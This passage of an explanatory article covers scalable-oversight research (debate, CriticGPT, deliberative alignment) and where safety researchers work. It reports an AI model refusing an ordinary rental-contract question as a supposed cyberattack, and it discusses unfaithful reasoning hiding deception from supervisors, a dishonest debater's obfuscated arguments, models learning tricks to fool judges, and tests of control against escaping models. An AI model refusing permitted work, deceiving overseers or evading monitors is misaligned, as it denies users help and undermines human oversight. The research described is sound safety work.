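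*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives some evidence that this is a practical problem. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as saying yes both to whether Titan is larger than Ganymede and to whether Ganymede is larger than Titan. If it gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments is probably not what produced the answer. The study used ordinary questions, without planted hints or other tricks, and found that models trained to reason were more faithful than others but still not entirely so. Deliberative alignment could make a model's behaviour safer even if its reasoning were partly unfaithful, but a supervisor could not then rely on the reasoning to catch a deceptive model.

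Researchers have continued to work on the method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (April 2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the underlying base model and uses this to improve safety when the model answers. OpenAI has also returned to self-criticism. Its job advertisement for alignment researchers describes training models to write "confessions" after answering, in which they honestly report their own shortcomings, including made-up facts, ignored instructions and scheming. Because the model has to report its own mistakes, this approach is closer to the DeepMind team's slogan than CriticGPT was, and it depends more on the model's honesty.

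By February 2026 Glaese was a vice president of research at OpenAI. In a podcast interview that month, Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, she said her teams were alignment, human data and Codex, the company's coding agent. The interview was about a failure of human checking in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks for testing AI systems that her human data team had helped to produce in 2024. Nearly a hundred software engineers had reviewed the candidate tasks, with three experts judging each one independently.

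Many bad tasks got through anyway. When OpenAI later examined 138 tasks that its models had trouble with, it found 49 whose tests rejected correct solutions, for example because a function had a different but reasonable name. Another 26 had tests for features that the task description never mentioned. Glaese's colleague Olivia Watkins explained that such faults are much easier to spot when reviewers can compare the test with a strong model's best attempt.

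### Anthropic

Ethan Perez was working with Anthropic by 2022, the year he co-wrote its red teaming paper with Ganguli and colleagues. In December 2022 he was also among the many co-authors of the company's paper on Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles so that people do not have to label each harmful one. Dario Amodei, who with Irving and Christiano had proposed debate, co-founded Anthropic and is its chief executive (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

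Perez also studied debate, as last author of a February 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and others that tested it on multiple-choice questions about short stories the judges had not read. According to McAleese and colleagues, judges were more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. This is encouraging because more persuasive models might have misled judges more often.

But it is an easier problem than reviewing code. Judges who haven't read a story lack information that a debater can supply with a well-chosen quotation, whereas a contractor looking at a difficult program has all the code and may still not understand it. McAleese and colleagues called such experiments a "toy setting", useful for early research, and gave that as a reason for testing CriticGPT on real requests.

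Uesato was at OpenAI in 2024, based on his work on o1. Whether he later joined Anthropic is unconfirmed, as is Vladimir Mikulik's employment after DeepMind. Two people who worked with other DeepMind alumni at OpenAI did move to Anthropic. Leike, who was last author on the CriticGPT paper, went there in May 2024 to lead similar work. Andrea Vallone, who co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper, joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

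### How unusual the departures were

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work, has compared hiring with departures across DeepMind. In the second quarter of 2023, the laboratory hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this ratio had fallen to about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Zeki's analysis covers 20,900 people at ten companies, but it excludes managers and may miss some staff because it relies on public information.

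Menick left before this decline, and McAleese and Trębacz were at OpenAI by June 2024, so none of the three left in the rush of 2026. But the ratio of hires to departures can't show whether departures were rare when they left, because it also depends on hiring. If a company hires 1,200 people in a year and 100 leave, its ratio is 12. If it hires 200 the next year and another 100 leave, the ratio drops to 2, even though the number of departures hasn't changed.

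Tracking the people listed on a single paper avoids that difficulty. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, listed 29 authors, and Zeki found that 13 of them have since left. At least three of the four core members of the Sparrow project had gone to OpenAI by the end of 2024, little more than two years after their paper. That is a faster loss, but four people are too few to say whether the team was unusual or whether language model researchers were in demand everywhere.

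Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* listed pay, computing power, a company's prospects and trust in its leaders among the things researchers weigh when they choose an employer.

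Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the recent losses, including low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory before 2023 "were asked to build products for Google". Pressure to build products can't explain Menick's departure, six months before ChatGPT's release and the race to compete with it. Zeki's founder linked the decline to DeepMind's stricter rules on publishing research, but those rules became public only in April 2025, after all five o1 contributors had reached OpenAI.

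## Careers at Google DeepMind, in government and in a nonprofit, 2023–2026

Several of Irving's collaborators stayed at DeepMind after he left in December 2023 and continued the work on debate. DeepMind had by then merged with Google's other main AI laboratory to become Google DeepMind. In February 2024 it brought its existing safety teams into a new organisation, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024).

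Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described the new structure in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Anca Dragan led the organisation. One part handled safety training for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Another, the AGI Safety and Alignment team, worked on extreme risks from future systems, and scalable oversight was now one of its subteams. Google DeepMind said the team had 30 to 50 people in 2024, depending on who was counted. Rohin Shah, who had advertised jobs with Irving in 2022, was leading the team in 2026.

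John Aslanides is the only one of Sparrow's four core members not known to have gone to OpenAI. He says on his personal website, which is undated but was online in April 2024, that he has been at DeepMind since 2017. Neither he nor anyone else from the team is confirmed to have moved to Gemini's post-training, though he would have been an obvious recruit because he had built reward models and training infrastructure for the team. The author lists of Gemini's technical reports can't settle the matter, because they cover many kinds of work. For example, Laura Weidinger, who works on evaluation, includes Gemini among the models she contributed to in *Selected Research*, her list of publications.

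Zachary Kenton and Jonah Brown-Cohen both published on debate after Irving left. Their current posts are unconfirmed too.

### Debates with a weak judge

In *On Scalable Oversight With Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Brown-Cohen, Shah and others had strong language models argue before a weaker one, which stood in for a person supervising a more capable system. Suppose the question is whether the butler in a short story stole a ring. In the direct-answer condition, the weak model answers by itself. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer that the researchers picked at random, so it is wrong about half the time, and the weak model can question it. In debate, one strong model argues that the butler stole the ring and another argues that he didn't.

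Judges did better with debate than with this kind of consultancy on every type of task. That is a fairly weak test of debate, since half of the consultants argued skillfully for the wrong answer with nobody to contradict them.

The comparison with direct answers was less encouraging. When only the debaters had read a text, debate helped a judge who would otherwise have had to guess. In theory, a good debate should be about as useful to the judge as reading the text, but Shah and colleagues report that it was significantly worse. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not make it more accurate than answering alone. The researchers also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate, an effect that must be large if debate is to supervise systems far beyond human ability.

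The researchers blamed the judges, since the arguments looked quite good. But they had not trained any of the models to debate or judge, so the experiments can't show how well debate works as a training method. The team planned to train its judges to behave more like people, then train the debaters and see whether the gaps closed. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), most of the team's work on oversight by then was experiments with debate, but none of that work had been published.

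The team published a study of people who checked facts in AI answers with an AI assistant. The evidence the assistant found helped them a lot. When they also saw its reasoning and confidence, some trusted it too much, and overall accuracy fell. This is a problem for debate, where the judge mostly reads models' reasoning, although an opponent is there to attack it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Irving's original theory assumed perfect debaters. Shah and his co-authors point out that it doesn't matter that a perfect AI system could refute a lie if the systems people actually train can't.

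Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras dealt with part of this problem in November 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation (polynomial time) and the judge needs much less, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Suppose the debaters have to add up 10,000 expenses. One writes out a running total, line by line. The other does the same sum and names the first line where their totals differ. The judge checks only that addition. The honest debater has to do the sum only once, and the dishonest one can't use extra computing power to make an incorrect addition correct.

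However, the honest debater's work grows with the length of an argument that a person could check. An AI system might find an answer quickly but need millions of steps to spell it out in that much detail. Shah and his colleagues wanted the work to depend instead on the length of the shorter argument that another AI system could judge.

A debater can avoid writing out every step by splitting its claim into parts and letting its opponent choose one to dispute. But a dishonest debater can then split an easy question into hard ones and hide its mistake among them. Beth Barnes's human debaters had discovered this trick at OpenAI, and it is now known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

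For example, suppose N is the product of two enormous primes. A computer can quickly show that N isn't prime without finding its divisors, which is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, splits the possible divisors up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no divisor of N. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The honest debater knows that N isn't prime, but can't tell which claim to dispute without factoring N. If it guesses, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and otherwise the judge sees it attack a true statement. Here the honest debater could show that N isn't prime by running the quick test in front of the judge, but there may be no such test for other questions, such as whether a complicated program is safe.

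Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that other kinds of scalable oversight, including constitutional AI, could run into the same problem once people can no longer check the results reliably. Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022.

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a way around it. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to pick one claim. In the example, it can give all 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. That leaves a 0.1% chance of a divisor in each range, and these chances add up to 100%, which fits the estimator's view that N has a divisor somewhere. The prover must now say which estimate is unreasonable, but it can't, because it doesn't know where the divisor is either.

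The proof that honesty wins depends on a stability assumption, and the same example shows why. Suppose N is prime, and this time the prover is honest and the estimator is not. The estimator again says 99.9% for every claim. The prover would have to persuade the judge that each figure should be 100%, which is very hard when the difference is so small. The guarantee therefore covers only questions where the honest side has an argument whose conclusion still holds despite small errors in the probabilities. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for AI safety have such arguments. The guarantee also assumes that neither side has vastly more computing power than the other. Shah and Farquhar describe the protocol as progress on the problem, which seems about right.

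### Testing systems in use

Weidinger was a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind in 2024, according to the biography for her conference talk *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems*. She argued in the talk that safety tests can miss hazards if they ignore who is using a system and for what purpose. In 2023, she and her colleagues had published a framework that added studies of how people interact with a model, and of its wider effects on society, to the usual tests of what the model can do.

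A chatbot might answer questions about medicine doses accurately in a standard test, where a researcher types in well-formed questions. The test would miss problems that a study of parents using the chatbot at home might find, such as many parents forgetting to give the child's weight and the chatbot not asking for it. If health services then replaced their telephone advice lines with the chatbot, one such fault could affect thousands of families in the same week.

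These studies are harder to run than a standard test. Weidinger listed several open problems, including the trade-off between cost and accuracy, finding representative participants, and getting their consent. When Google DeepMind decided what to test before launching Gemini, it drew on earlier research by her and others that mapped both expected and observed harms.

In May 2026 Weidinger's website described her as a responsible AI researcher and speaker. Her current employer is unconfirmed. That August, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. It is not known whether Weidinger was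 on the team.

### Irving in government

Irving joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, as a research director in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. He recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that in his first few days, colleagues asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies.

At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he spent 20% of his time on alignment and the rest on almost everything else the institute studied. The work varied with how far off a danger seemed. Companies already had safeguards to stop people from using chatbots to make biological weapons, so AISI's researchers could try to break them. No company had defences against a model trying to escape control, so the researchers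 invented some and had one group attack what another had built. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors to guard against such models.

Irving continued to work on debate at AISI. He posted a sketch of a safety case based on debate in May 2025, a month before the prover-estimator protocol appeared. AISI also began to fund alignment research elsewhere. It launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and put the total at £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants.

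When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed that most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, which had the strongest models and the most computing power. He later called this belief "a bad take". He wrote that some work does need a company's resources, such as reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. But he thought people at a company can easily come to believe that only this research matters, partly because of groupthink.

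### Sequent, then Resolution

In 2026 Irving left AISI to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, but planned to stay on as an adviser. His new nonprofit, Sequent, brought together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch in June. The founders then learned that a friend's new company was also called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the nonprofit would be renamed Resolution.

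The nonprofit Resolution confirmed its funding in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is its only backer so far. The funder's chief executive called the grant its largest yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

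Irving and his co-founders think AI companies rely too heavily on experiments with today's models, and that these experiments can't give much confidence about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In its launch post, Sequent said it planned to look for proofs that a training method such as debate becomes safe given enough data and training time. The founders want to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove it for real neural networks. They want several fields in one organization because methods like debate raise questions in more than one. For example, even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate, training may never find it, and predicting whether it will is a problem for learning theory.

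They also expect AI to do much of the work. Models had recently begun to make progress in research mathematics, and a proof is easier to check than most scientific results. But a correct proof can still rest on a poor definition of safety. The founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that the best human researchers are still better at it than AI.

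Some of Resolution's staff have doubts about its research. Jeremy Gillen joined the nonprofit to work on agent foundations, the theory of what minds and goals are. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he wrote that his research probably won't be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race towards it is generally more important than technical safety work. He also worried that research on automation could make AI more capable, though his best guess was that Resolution would avoid this. Irving had faced much the same objection at DeepMind in 2022.

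### Where safety researchers should work

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments. He argued that the companies already employ many of them, so one more adds less there than in a government or a nonprofit, and colleagues will pick up some of the work of anyone who leaves. He agreed that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. Governments also offered him things a company couldn't, including close contact with national security officials. Other governments paid more attention to outside research when AISI presented it alongside its own research.

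In a 2026 job advertisement for Shah's team, Google DeepMind made the case for staying at the company. It said that its researchers can use frontier models, find out how the company made them, and run experiments that need a lot of computing power, and that Google's policies may influence other companies. The founders of Sequent conceded much of this but gave two reasons for staying outside. They said they could speak more loudly if they found that alignment was very hard, and they feared that inside a company urgent work on current products would crowd out everything else.

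Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind now works closely with the people who build Gemini, a change Shah and Farquhar see as an improvement. The team used to avoid Gemini's immediate problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar expect the AI systems that will soon speed up AI research to resemble today's models, so methods that work now have a good chance of working then.

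Irving trusts that kind of extrapolation less. He traces the disagreement to OpenAI in about 2018, when Dario Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would stay good as it grew. Irving's counterexample is Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racism in factual answers but then wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that a stronger model would not make such a crude mistake. Irving replied that Claude Fable, a far stronger model, had recently refused to help with his question about a rental contract because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack.

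Both examples show that training can carry over badly to a new kind of request, but they don't show what happens when a model becomes more capable than its supervisors, which worries Irving most. His example from the board game Go comes closer. A program trained only to beat one fixed, weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. A model trained to satisfy a human judge could likewise learn tricks that work on the judge.

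But Shah's team is mostly preparing for systems of roughly human intelligence that work much faster than people, and Irving is preparing for the systems that come after those. Both could be right about their own problem, in which case a researcher's best employer depends on the project. Someone who wants to change how Gemini is trained has to be at Google, while a complexity theorist can work almost anywhere. Shah's team already acts on this to some extent. It says many of its ideas don't need a company's resources, and it advised more than 70 outside projects in two years.

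Even theorists may still need the companies' help. Resolution's plan to automate its research depends on very strong models, and the founders expect companies to hold back some of the best ones for long periods. They hope good security will persuade the companies to share these models, but acknowledge that a company may not always be free to decide.
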